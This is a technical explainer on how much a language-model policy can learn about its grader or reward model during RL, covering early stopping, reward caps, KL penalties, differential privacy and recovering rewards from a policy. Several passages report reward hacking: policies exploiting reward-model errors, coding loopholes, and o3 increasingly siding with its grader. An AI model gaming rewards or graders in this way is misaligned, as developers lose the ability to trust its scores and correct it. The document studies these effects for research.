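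A policy also can't learn much from a score about words it was almost certain to write. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) draws on an earlier theorem that an action can carry no more information about the outcome than the policy's uncertainty when choosing it. Most tokens in a chain of reasoning are nearly certain, so the policy learns from a score mainly at the few points where it might have written something else.

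Training until the policy is optimal also limits what gets through. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much an environment's best policy reveals about that environment. If every policy is equally likely to be the best, it reveals n log₂ m bits for n situations with m possible actions each. For 750 questions with four candidate answers each, that is 1,500 bits, however many answers the grader has scored. The best policy reveals which answer scored highest but not by how much. A policy that still varies its answers can reveal more through its probabilities.

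### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often produces large improvements within tens of steps, even with budgets this small. It also tends to work better than training a model on its own successful answers, which supplies far more data. A plausible explanation is that the original model already has most of the abilities it needs, so the rewards only have to select among them, which takes few bits.

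The same reasoning applies to what a policy learns from a grader. If the policy already distinguishes a million kinds of question, singling out one kind takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Verdicts that follow no pattern must be encoded individually, and with a grader that accepts 35% of answers, each takes 0.93 bits. In principle, 320,000 bits could therefore encode about 340,000 unrelated verdicts or 16,000 categories. Stopping after a tenth of the run leaves room for 34,000 verdicts or 1,600 categories, and the grader may have fewer categories than that. Gradient descent is much less efficient than an ideal code, but the comparison shows that a smaller budget excludes unrelated verdicts before it excludes categories.

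The twelve verdicts that determined whether policies would name the capitals of former states are consistent with this. At 32 questions per step, a run has covered all 750 training questions by step 24 of 120. Stopping there would remove 80% of the scored replies, but the policy would still have received a verdict on each of the twelve questions. Stopping early would mainly prevent the policy from memorizing individual wrong answers, which depends on repetition. Yue and Vance did not test such a short run, though. Even their policies that saw each question only once trained for all 120 steps, so they presumably saw more examples of every category than a 24-step run would provide.

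A grader's strictness, measured by the share of answers it accepts, is an even coarser property. The policies' abstention rates tracked this share, and a curve fitted to Qwen predicted Llama's abstention rate with an R² of 0.85. One step produces up to 256 verdicts, which would be enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 35% to within about 3 percentage points if the verdicts were independent. Replies to the same question are not independent, so the true error would be larger, but a handful of steps should be plenty to estimate the grader's strictness.

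Similar evidence comes from direct alignment methods, which skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length. A tight limit on how far the policy can move from the reference seems to favor learning that longer is better over learning subtler preferences.

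Some effects build up slowly. OpenAI's o3 increasingly tended to side with its grader over the training run, so stopping earlier might have left this tendency weaker, though early snapshots already showed some of it.

### Stopping where quality peaks

The standard account of where quality peaks comes from Gao and colleagues, who used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then trained a policy against each. The reward model's score kept rising during policy training, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. Lambert describes the same pattern in ordinary RLHF runs.

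With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold scores:

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β′ ln d)

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − β′d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β′ (unrelated to the KL weight β) sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β′ − 1), and the entire gain is lost when d is e times larger, which is about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling loses its gain at four times the peak's KL. Larger reward models had smaller β′, so quality peaked at a higher KL. Policy size had little effect on the peak's location, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL.

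The first formula also fits direct alignment methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Those methods have no separate reward model to probe, so overoptimization can occur without probing. A curve that turns down therefore isn't by itself evidence that a policy has been learning about its grader.

The policy starts exploiting the reward model's errors before true quality peaks. The peak is the point where the harm from those errors catches up with the benefit of training. Gao and colleagues prove that exploitation starts early for a simple case in which the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the variance of the quality is three times that of the noise, only 75% of any gain in score is real, throughout training.

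In the same experiments, the researchers varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty just made the score level off sooner. They compare this effect to early stopping, and warn that the finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

At the same KL divergence, early stopping and a KL penalty give similar quality, but they can allow different amounts of information through. KL divergence is a poor guide to how many of a policy's answers have been scored. If one run stops at step 1,000 and a penalty holds another at the same KL until step 4,000, their gold scores match, but the second policy has submitted four times as many answers, so the limit on what it could have learned is up to four times as high. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so stopping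 halfway cuts KL by about three-quarters but the number of answers by only half.

### Rules for when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that needs no independent check on quality. It studies small decision problems, such as finding a way through a grid. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward, the imperfect one that the developer has, until it reaches a face, and then along the face. If the true reward points less than 90 degrees away from the proxy, the true reward rises until the point reaches the first face, but it may fall once the path bends.

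Their rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where θ is the largest angle the developer believes possible between the proxy and the true reward, and ‖R‖ is the most that one unit of movement could gain. For an angle of 30 degrees, training stops when progress falls below half of that maximum. They prove that until then, every true reward within the angle is still rising.

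In about 30,000 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The early-stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it gave up an average of 10–44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer's θ is too small. The experiments also computed each policy from a complete table of rewards, so every entry was available to the algorithm before the first step. In that setting, stopping early limits what the policy does but not the information available to training. It limits that information only when training receives scored answers one at a time, as with language models.

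For language models the angle is hard to estimate, and newer rules rely on monitoring the run instead. The rule in *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run after its score on a held-out evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best earlier version. In a simulated computing cluster, the rule caught 99% of the runs that were overoptimizing and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every RLHF run at a fixed point also stopped 64.5% of the healthy runs, and a rule based on training loss missed more than half of the overoptimizing ones. The researchers programmed the simulator so that quality rises and then falls, so the results test the stopping rule rather than RLHF itself.

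The rule waits for two falls in the evaluation results, which takes a while when evaluations come every 15% of a run, so it saved only about 10% of the planned computing. It limits what the policy retains, because anything learned after the saved version is lost if the developer deletes the later weights.

A more direct trigger for stopping is a detector of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training Llama 2 when such a detector raised an alarm. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the resulting model above those from an ordinary run and a run with a KL penalty.

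A fixed number of training steps is a poor stopping rule, as *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found in 325 coding runs with known loopholes. It recorded the first step at which at least half of a policy's answers exploited a loophole. That step varied between repeats of the same run, and policies that cheated more before training did not always reach it sooner. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the typical step for a larger one with a median error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of the larger model. When the same problems were reordered, policies reached the 50% mark 96.6% later.

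Collecting more answers per problem made the trick take over sooner. This may be because the policy can't be rewarded for a trick until it appears, and it is more likely to appear in a larger group. A trick used in 1% of answers has a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 and a 47% chance in a group of 64. The first reward comes long before half of the answers use the trick, so training would have to stop well before any sign of trouble to keep the policy from discovering the trick at all, rather than just keep it rare.

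### Capping the reward

Constrained optimization limits how high the reward scores may go, but not how many answers are scored. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations using two component rewards. One measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other checked whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They first trained policies on each reward alone, with no KL penalty, and compared each policy's reward score with an average of other measures of text quality. Quality rose until the score reached a certain value and then fell, so they used that value as the threshold for each reward. Fitting both rewards together gave a different pair of thresholds, which worked better than the pair found separately.

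The main training run then keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while each component reward meets its threshold. A Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight that training adjusts as it goes, enforces each condition. The multiplier changes in proportion to

threshold − current average score.

If the threshold is 0.20 and the average is 0.15, the multiplier grows and training pushes the policy harder toward that reward. If the average is 0.23, the multiplier shrinks.

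The researchers tried thresholds as floors, as ceilings and as exact targets. Exact targets did best by the end of training, with floors close behind. Ceilings did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. Raising the thresholds by 10% led to overoptimization, and lowering them by 10% made quality level off too low. Exact targets also held up better than ordinary PPO when both were trained for three times as long.

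How much a policy keeps learning from the reward model after reaching the threshold probably depends on whether the threshold is a floor or an exact target, though this is an inference from the design and not a measured result. With a floor, the multiplier shrinks toward its minimum. The reward model still scores answers to check that the floor holds, but the scores have little influence on the weights. With an exact target, the multiplier can turn negative, so training discourages high-scoring answers. The scores then keep shaping the policy in both directions until the run ends, and the information budget keeps growing.

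All three versions constrain averages. A policy can average 0.5 by scoring 0.5 every time, or by scoring 0 on half its answers and 1 on the rest. Training stops pushing the policy's average into the range where the reward model overrates answers most, but a single answer can still land there and receive a score.

Clipping each score separately would close that gap. With 16 equally likely score levels, the reward carries 4 bits. Giving every answer in the top half the same reward reduces this to 2.5 bits. When 95% of the policy's answers reach the cap, the reward carries about 0.4 bits, and the differences among the capped answers stay permanently hidden. An algorithm that also divides each score by the spread of its group would partly undo this, because it magnifies the small differences that remain.

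A cap that works by changing the reward weights during training can also reveal information about the individual rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that with a fixed weighted sum, the policy can't trace a change in the total to any one component. Changing the weights weakens that protection. Suppose an answer earns 1.0 when both weights are 1, and 0.7 after the second weight has dropped to 0.5. Anyone who knows the weights can work out that the two component scores are 0.4 and 0.6. It is unknown whether a policy's parameters ever retain this separation.

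The threshold also carries information. Specifying it to one part in a hundred takes under 7 bits, but those bits come from the measure of true quality and show where the reward model stops being reliable. A policy trained to an exact target settles at that score, so an outsider who can run the reward model on the policy's answers can work out the threshold. In another version, the researchers search for the thresholds during training by repeatedly checking true quality, and each adjustment passes on a little more of what those checks found.

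With only one reward model, a threshold of the floor type amounts to a KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested this case, with a learned reward model as the only constraint and closeness to the reference policy as the goal. For a multiplier μ, the policy maximizes

−KL + μ(score − threshold).

Dividing by μ does not change which policy is best, and it turns the expression into the score minus KL/μ, plus a constant. This is ordinary KL-penalized training with β = 1/μ, so a multiplier of 4 corresponds to a β of 0.25. The threshold only sets β, and the final policy can reveal exactly as much about the reward model as the best policy under a KL penalty with that β.

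## How much can a KL penalty keep from showing in a model's answers?

A KL penalty limits how strongly the reward model's scores can shape the policy's answers. For an ideally trained policy, a short calculation gives this limit. Most of the results below are theorems about that ideal policy, so they apply to a real policy only if training brings it close to the ideal.

### The best policy under a penalty

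For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward model's score for answer y. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way to train without a separate reward model, derives the solution in a few lines. Define

Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) and π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

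where dividing by Z makes the probabilities π*(y) add up to 1. Solving the second equation for the score gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. With this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference policy cancels out, leaving

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

where KL(π ‖ π*) is the KL divergence of π from π*. Training can't change Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions, so π* is the best policy and the only best one.

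The best policy, π*, therefore starts from the reference policy's probabilities, multiplies each by e^(score/β) and rescales them. Suppose again that the reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each, and A scores one point more. At β = 1 the best policy gives A 73% of the time, for a net gain of 0.12 points. A policy that gives A 90% of the time gains only 0.03. The shortfall of 0.09 is exactly β times that policy's KL divergence from π*. Liu (2026) proves the same equality for tasks with many steps in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*.

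### A ceiling on how far an answer can rise

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, every factor e^(r(y)/β) is at least 1, and so is Z. It follows that

π*(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ e^(1/β).

No answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The last column below shows what happens to an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million, if that answer scores 1 and all others score 0.

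| β | Ceiling e^(1/β) | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving β squares the ceiling, so a modest change in the penalty can make an answer that users would rarely see appear most of the time. If the scores span ten points instead of one, the ceiling becomes e^(10/β), so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores.

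If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the policy trained with a KL penalty does too. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) therefore measures coverage by how much probability the reference policy gives to high-reward answers. Language models give almost every string a tiny probability, so in practice the excluded answers are those too rare to come up during training.

The ceiling can also be understood as a limit on search. *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, a short tutorial, describes how to sample from π* without training, by drawing answers from the reference policy until one is accepted. Each answer y is accepted with probability e^((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible score. With scores between 0 and 1, this takes at most e^(1/β) draws on average. At β = 1, the best policy is therefore at most as selective as a search through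 about three of the reference policy's answers, but at β = 0.1 it can be as selective as a search through about 22,000.

These limits apply to the penalized optimum for a single answer or a text written token by token. If each of H steps can earn up to one point, the ceiling for a whole text is e^(H/β). Liu explains that the argument fails when the environment responds at random, as a search engine or a human user might. The policy then chooses each step by the average value of what may follow, and the factors from successive steps no longer combine into one factor for the total reward. Liu proves a weaker limit for this case, which allows events that are rare under the best policy to be much rarer under the reference policy.

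An experiment with images gave the result we would expect from the ceiling. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, with a version trained by reinforcement learning under a small KL penalty. On 398 new prompts, one image from the trained version was worth about 7.5 from the original with a perfect judge picking the best. With 128 tries at each hard prompt, the trained version solved 20 prompts that the original missed and missed 3 that the original solved. With 1,024 tries, the original solved half of the 20. Training had mostly made rare successes common. However, the experiment did not vary the penalty, and any policy that learns only from its own samples would tend to show the same pattern.

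### What one answer can reveal

Suppose an observer knows the prompt and the reference policy but not the reward function R, and sees one answer from the trained policy. On average, the answer reduces the observer's uncertainty about R by the mutual information between R and the answer. This can't exceed the trained policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy if the developers chose the reference policy independently of R.

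To prove this, let π_R be the policy that results from training on R, and let π̄ be the average of these policies over all the reward functions that the observer considers possible. The log-ratio in the KL divergence splits in two:

ln [π_R(y) / π_ref(y)] = ln [π_R(y) / π̄(y)] + ln [π̄(y) / π_ref(y)].

Now average each term over reward functions and answers. The left side becomes the average KL divergence from the reference policy. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information, and the last becomes KL(π̄ ‖ π_ref), which is never negative. Therefore

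information in one answer ≤ average KL divergence from the reference policy.

The idea comes from research on agents with hidden goals. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent, Alice, who knows which goal earns a reward, while a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. They rewarded mutual information between Alice's goal and her actions when Bob was a friend and penalized it when he was a rival. If that information is zero, Bob can only guess. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) derived the inequality above for a default policy that cannot see the goal. A reference policy chosen without knowledge of the reward plays the same role in RLHF.

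A small example shows how the information depends on β. The reference policy gives four answers equally often. One of them, chosen at random, earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The best policy gives the rewarded answer with probability e^(1/β) / (e^(1/β) + 3).

- At β = 1 that probability is 47.5%, and each of the other answers has 17.5%. One answer reveals 0.17 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rewarded one.
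- At β = 0.2 it is 98.0%, and one answer reveals 1.83 bits.

Here the average policy π̄ equals the reference policy, so the information equals the KL divergence. As β approaches zero, the policy always gives the rewarded answer and reveals all 2 bits, which agrees with the formula for optimal policies in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*.

A lemma in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) implies that, for any set of answers with scores between 0 and 1, the best policy's KL divergence is at most 1/(8β²) nats. At β = 1, this limit is 0.18 bits, barely more than the divergence in the example. Doubling β cuts the limit to a quarter.

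The inequality holds for every policy, however it was trained, and also covers best-of-n sampling. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) from the reference policy, so an answer reveals at most that much about the reward model used to pick it.

The bound can greatly overstate leakage. If every plausible reward model scores polite answers higher, training on any of them makes the policy more polite. This raises the KL divergence, but a polite answer doesn't help an observer work out which reward model the developers used.

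The bound can also miss leakage when the reference policy isn't independent of the reward. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on example answers before reinforcement learning, and the people who write those examples may share the annotators' tastes or be the annotators themselves. Even if β were so large that the policy stayed identical to the reference, with a KL divergence of zero, its answers would still show those tastes. In that case, the bound limits only what an answer reveals beyond what the reference policy already does.

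Information also accumulates over answers, so a hundred answers can reveal up to a hundred times the limit for one. In the four-answer example at β = 1, an observer who sees one answer and guesses that it is the rewarded one is right 47.5% of the time, while one who sees 50 answers and picks the most frequent is right about 99% of the time. An observer who can read the policy's probabilities doesn't need samples.

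### Differential privacy

Mutual information is an average over everything the observer might learn. An annotator may want the stronger assurance that nobody can tell from the policy's answers how that annotator judged a particular pair. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for this kind of assurance. NIST, the US standards agency, says the US Census Bureau and large technology companies use it, and has published guidelines for evaluating claims about it.

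An old survey method shows how a KL penalty can limit what a model's answers reveal. Each person who hears a sensitive yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes then say "yes" 75% of the time, and the others say it 25% of the time. A "yes" triples the odds that the person's true answer is yes but doesn't prove it, and researchers can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes.

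In general, a randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S).

The survey has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. By Bayes' rule, an output can change an observer's odds about one entry by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.2, an observer's suspicion can rise from 50% to at most 55%. A looser version of the definition allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ.

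In RLHF, the dataset consists of annotators' comparisons between two answers to a prompt. The prompts and answers are often public, so a narrower notion, label privacy, protects only the annotator's choice.

### The penalty as a source of privacy

Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by adding noise, which makes results less accurate. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that a policy trained with a KL penalty already samples its answers at random. The optimal such policy, π*, is almost identical to the exponential mechanism, a standard privacy tool that selects each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its quality. The only difference is that π* also weights options by the reference policy, which does not affect the privacy guarantee.

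Let Δr be the most by which changing one judgment can move the score of any answer. For neighboring datasets D and D′,

π_D(y) / π_D′(y) = e^((r_D(y) − r_D′(y))/β) × Z_D′ / Z_D.

The first factor is at most e^(Δr/β). Every term in Z also changes by at most that factor, so the ratio of the two Z's has the same limit. The product is at most e^(2Δr/β), and one sampled answer is therefore ε-private with

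ε = 2Δr/β.

If one judgment can move a score by 0.01 and β is 0.1, then ε is 0.2, which is strong protection. Doubling β would halve ε to 0.1.

The guarantee is sometimes stronger than this. In *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019) show that shifting every score by the same amount does not weaken privacy, because the shift cancels out. The guarantee depends on the difference between the largest and smallest change in score. If a judgment raises some scores by 0.01 and lowers none, ε is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

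For RLHF, Zhang and colleagues also derive how far one judgment can move the scores. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of d fixed features, that the weights have length at most B, and that the n comparisons vary enough in every direction of the feature space. With k as a constant that is smaller when this coverage is better, they obtain

ε = (2 + 2e^(2B)) · k · d / (nβ).

With B = 1, k = 1, β = 0.1 and 100,000 comparisons, ε is 0.17 for 100 features. For 4,096 features, a typical last-layer width for a model with 8 billion parameters, ε is 6.9, which allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of nearly 1,000. Raising B from 1 to 3 makes ε 48 times larger. Since ε is an upper limit, actual leakage may be much lower. The linear assumption also rules out learning features from the comparisons, which real reward models do.

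### Why the guarantee is weak in practice

The guarantee covers one sampled answer. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining private outputs, the ε values of separate answers add up. A hundred answers at ε = 0.2 each give a total of ε = 20, which would allow the odds to change by a factor of up to 485 million, so there is almost no protection.

The basic rule assumes the worst case for every answer, so more careful accounting gives a smaller total. Dong and colleagues find that exponential mechanisms allow about four times as many queries for the same privacy loss as general-purpose rules do, if the observer fixes the queries in advance. From the property behind their results, one can calculate that the total for a hundred answers has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding about 5.8. The average evidence from those hundred answers is at most 0.5 nats, enough to raise a suspicion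 from 50% to about 62%. But that average grows in proportion to the number of answers, and a widely used assistant gives millions of them.

The protection also covers only single judgments, so an annotator who made 50 comparisons could have ε = 10 instead of 0.2, even for one answer. It doesn't cover tastes that annotators share. If nearly all of them prefer long answers, removing one judgment leaves the preference in place, and the policy can show it without violating anyone's differential privacy.

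The theorem also assumes that training reaches π* exactly. Zhang and colleagues allow for some error. If every answer's probability is within a factor of e^a of its value under π*, ε grows by 2a. Even a factor of two adds 1.4 to ε, seven times the original 0.2. A low KL divergence from π* doesn't rule out such errors on rare answers.

Training can also stay far from π* for a long time. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the reference policy gives the best answer at least one time in six. They prove that a basic policy-gradient method can make that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises. The method then needs exponentially many steps to recover, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty. The privacy guarantee and the e^(1/β) ceiling apply to π*, so they may not hold for a policy stuck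 at such a point. The mutual-information bound still holds, because it doesn't require an optimal policy.

Training a real network on one prompt also affects its answers to others, whereas in π* the answers to a prompt depend only on the scores for that prompt. In Yue and Vance's experiment, changing twelve verdicts made Llama 18 times as likely to refuse unseen questions about the capitals of former states. If each verdict could change the probability of a refusal by at most a factor of e^ε, twelve could change it by at most e^(12ε), so ε must have been at least 0.24 for a single answer. Yue and Vance did not measure privacy, so this bound is inferred from their refusal rates. They also used the verdicts directly as rewards instead of training a reward model on them.

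Protecting the whole policy, rather than one answer from it, requires noise at some stage. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) studies KL-penalized training in which the annotators' choices are made private before the learning algorithm receives them. The standard method is to reverse each choice with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1 and 45% at ε = 0.2. No later step can undo this protection, so it covers the policy's weights, its probabilities and any number of its answers. With n comparisons, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from the best penalized reward is proportional to 1/((e^ε − 1)²n), so strengthening the privacy from ε = 1 to ε = 0.2 requires about 60 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

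## What can a policy learn about the reward model despite a KL penalty?

The limit on what one answer can reveal applies to someone who sees only the policy's answers. Someone who can also read the answers' probabilities can learn far more about the reward model, because a KL penalty shrinks the effect of score differences on those probabilities but doesn't remove it. The policy's weights determine the probabilities, so the information stays in the policy after training.

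### Recovering scores from probabilities

Rearranging the previous section's formula for the best policy gives the score of an answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two answers' scores. Anyone who can look up both models' probabilities can therefore recover every difference, for any β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) gives an intuitive reason. It treats the reference policy as a prior, the reward as evidence and the trained policy as the posterior, so an observer who knows the prior and the posterior can work out the evidence.

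In the previous section's four-answer example, where one answer scores one point more than the rest, the best policy at β = 1 gives that answer 47.5% of the time and each of the others 17.5%. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is 1, and multiplying it by β gives the one-point gap in reward. At β = 10 the policy has barely moved, with 26.9% for the best answer and 24.4% for each of the others, but the logarithm is now 0.1, and multiplying it by 10 gives 1 again. An observer who doesn't know β can still learn how the answers rank and how large the gaps are relative to one another.

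A strong penalty does make the scores harder to recover in practice. Training never reaches the ideal policy exactly, and recovering the scores multiplies the error by β. If one probability is off by 1%, the recovered score is off by 0.002 at β = 0.2 and by 0.1 at β = 10. An observer without access to the probabilities must also estimate them by counting answers. The last column below shows how many sampled answers are needed to measure the one-point gap with a standard error of 0.01, using the usual formula for an estimated log-ratio.

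| β | Best answer | Each other answer | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.9% | 24.4% | 7.8 million |
| 1 | 47.5% | 17.5% | 78,000 |
| 0.4 | 80.2% | 6.6% | 26,000 |
| 0.2 | 98.0% | 0.66% | 61,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.0045% | 2.2 million |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 0.0000002% | 12 billion |

The gap is hard to measure under a strong penalty because the answers are almost equally common, and under a weak one because the policy rarely gives the low-scoring answers.

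The prompt-only term remains unknown, so the observer can't tell whether the reward model scores all the answers to a prompt high or all of them low. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that adding such a term to a reward changes neither the human choices it predicts under the Bradley–Terry model nor the best policy. The log-ratios therefore omit only a term that the annotators' comparisons never determined.

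*Direct Preference Optimization* introduces a training method that relies on this relationship. The method adjusts the policy until differences in β ln (π/π_ref) predict the annotators' choices, using the same loss that normally trains a reward model. The policy then serves as its own reward model. In this method, β only sets how many points of reward equal one nat of log-ratio, so a larger β doesn't reduce what the policy stores about the annotators' preferences.

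### Why a greedy policy reveals less

The central difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning is that many rewards can explain the same behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how many. If a policy always takes the best action, an observer learns little more than that no other action is better. That action could earn any positive reward while the others earn zero, or all the actions could earn the same reward.

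The situation changes if the policy also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. This entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that gives every action equal probability. For a bonus of weight λ, Cao and colleagues prove that an observed policy π fits exactly one reward for each choice of a function v:

reward(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v in the next state).

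Here s is the current state, a is the action, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The function v gives the policy's expected total reward from each state onwards, including the bonus. Only v remains unknown, because the policy's behavior doesn't determine it.

With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy determines n(k − 1) of them and leaves n free. For example, 750 questions with four candidate answers each have 3,000 scores. The probabilities of a penalized policy reveal 2,250 differences between scores and leave one unknown constant per question. A greedy policy reveals only the best answer to each question, which amounts to the 1,500 bits calculated earlier.

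Korbak and Perez show that maximizing the reward alone makes a language model collapse, losing the variety of its original answers. A KL penalty prevents this, and as a side effect the policy keeps a detailed record of how the reward model scored answers other than the highest-scoring ones. A policy trained without the penalty would exploit the reward model's errors more but, if training ran to the end, would reveal less about those other scores. Real runs stop well before that point, so the difference is smaller in practice.

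For text, each state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. An observer can't tell how much each token contributed, because v can take any value at every step. But without discounting, the v terms cancel over a whole answer except for the one at the prompt, so the observer can recover the total score up to the usual constant.

Observing more policies sometimes helps with that constant. Cao and colleagues show that two policies trained on the same reward can determine it up to a single overall constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test of the rank of a matrix built from the two environments. They also find that no number of policies is enough when part of the state changes regardless of what the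 agent does. This seems to apply to prompts in single-turn training, since they come from the developers' dataset whatever the policy answers. If so, even someone who sees many policies trained on the same reward model cannot learn how its scores compare between prompts.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how quickly an observer who has only samples can recover a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error of the recovered weights falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, so a hundred times as many demonstrations make the typical error ten times smaller. Their error measure counts errors most heavily for the features that affect behavior most.

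They also prove that fitting a policy to demonstrations by maximum likelihood is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over a matching set of rewards. A developer who trains one model to imitate another's answers therefore also gets an estimate of the original model's reward, if the reference policy is known.

### Reconstructions from trained language models

The toxicity experiment in *Insights from the Inverse* used sampled text rather than log-ratios. The researchers trained Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters with PPO and a KL term. They then fitted a new scorer, a single linear layer on top of a language model's internal activations, to rate non-toxic sentences above toxic ones by a margin.

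On 500 test sentences, the scorer classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the original reward model. When the RLHF run had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50%, no better than chance. In a simpler demonstration with short sentences about people and adjectives, the recovered scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the true scores.

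The accuracy figures probably overstate how much of the reward model the method recovered. They measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the reward model's own scores, so a scorer could be highly accurate without reproducing any of the reward model's mistakes. The researchers also sorted the training sentences into toxic and non-toxic beforehand, which gave the method some of the information it was meant to recover.

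The fit was not unique either. Of the 60 versions saved during fitting, eight classified sentences about equally well but spread their scores differently, with some giving toxic text very low scores and others giving clean text high ones. Log-ratios could have distinguished between these versions, because they determine the size of each gap in reward as well as its direction. The later *IR³* provides stronger evidence of recovery, because its reconstructed reward was good enough to train a near-copy of the original policy.

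### What the penalty does not charge for

A KL penalty penalizes a policy for changing the probabilities of its answers to the training prompts. Because the penalty is summed over tokens and averaged over prompts, the policy can still learn about the reward model in several ways with little or no penalty.

Averaging over prompts hides large changes on rare ones. If a policy switches completely to an answer that the reference gives once in 22,000 tries, it moves by 10 nats on that prompt, but the average over 10,000 prompts rises by only 0.001 nats. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the complete switch still subtracts one point on that prompt. If scores run from 0 to 1, the policy gains nothing by switching completely, though it would still gain by giving the answer half the time. A limit on the average KL divergence imposes no such penalty on individual prompts, and the switch would use only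 one five-thousandth of a 5-nat limit. Someone who knew which prompt to try could learn up to 10 nats about the reward model from a single answer.

The KL penalty applies only to prompts that come up in training. In Yue and Vance's runs, it therefore never measured the refusals that spread to unseen capitals of former states.

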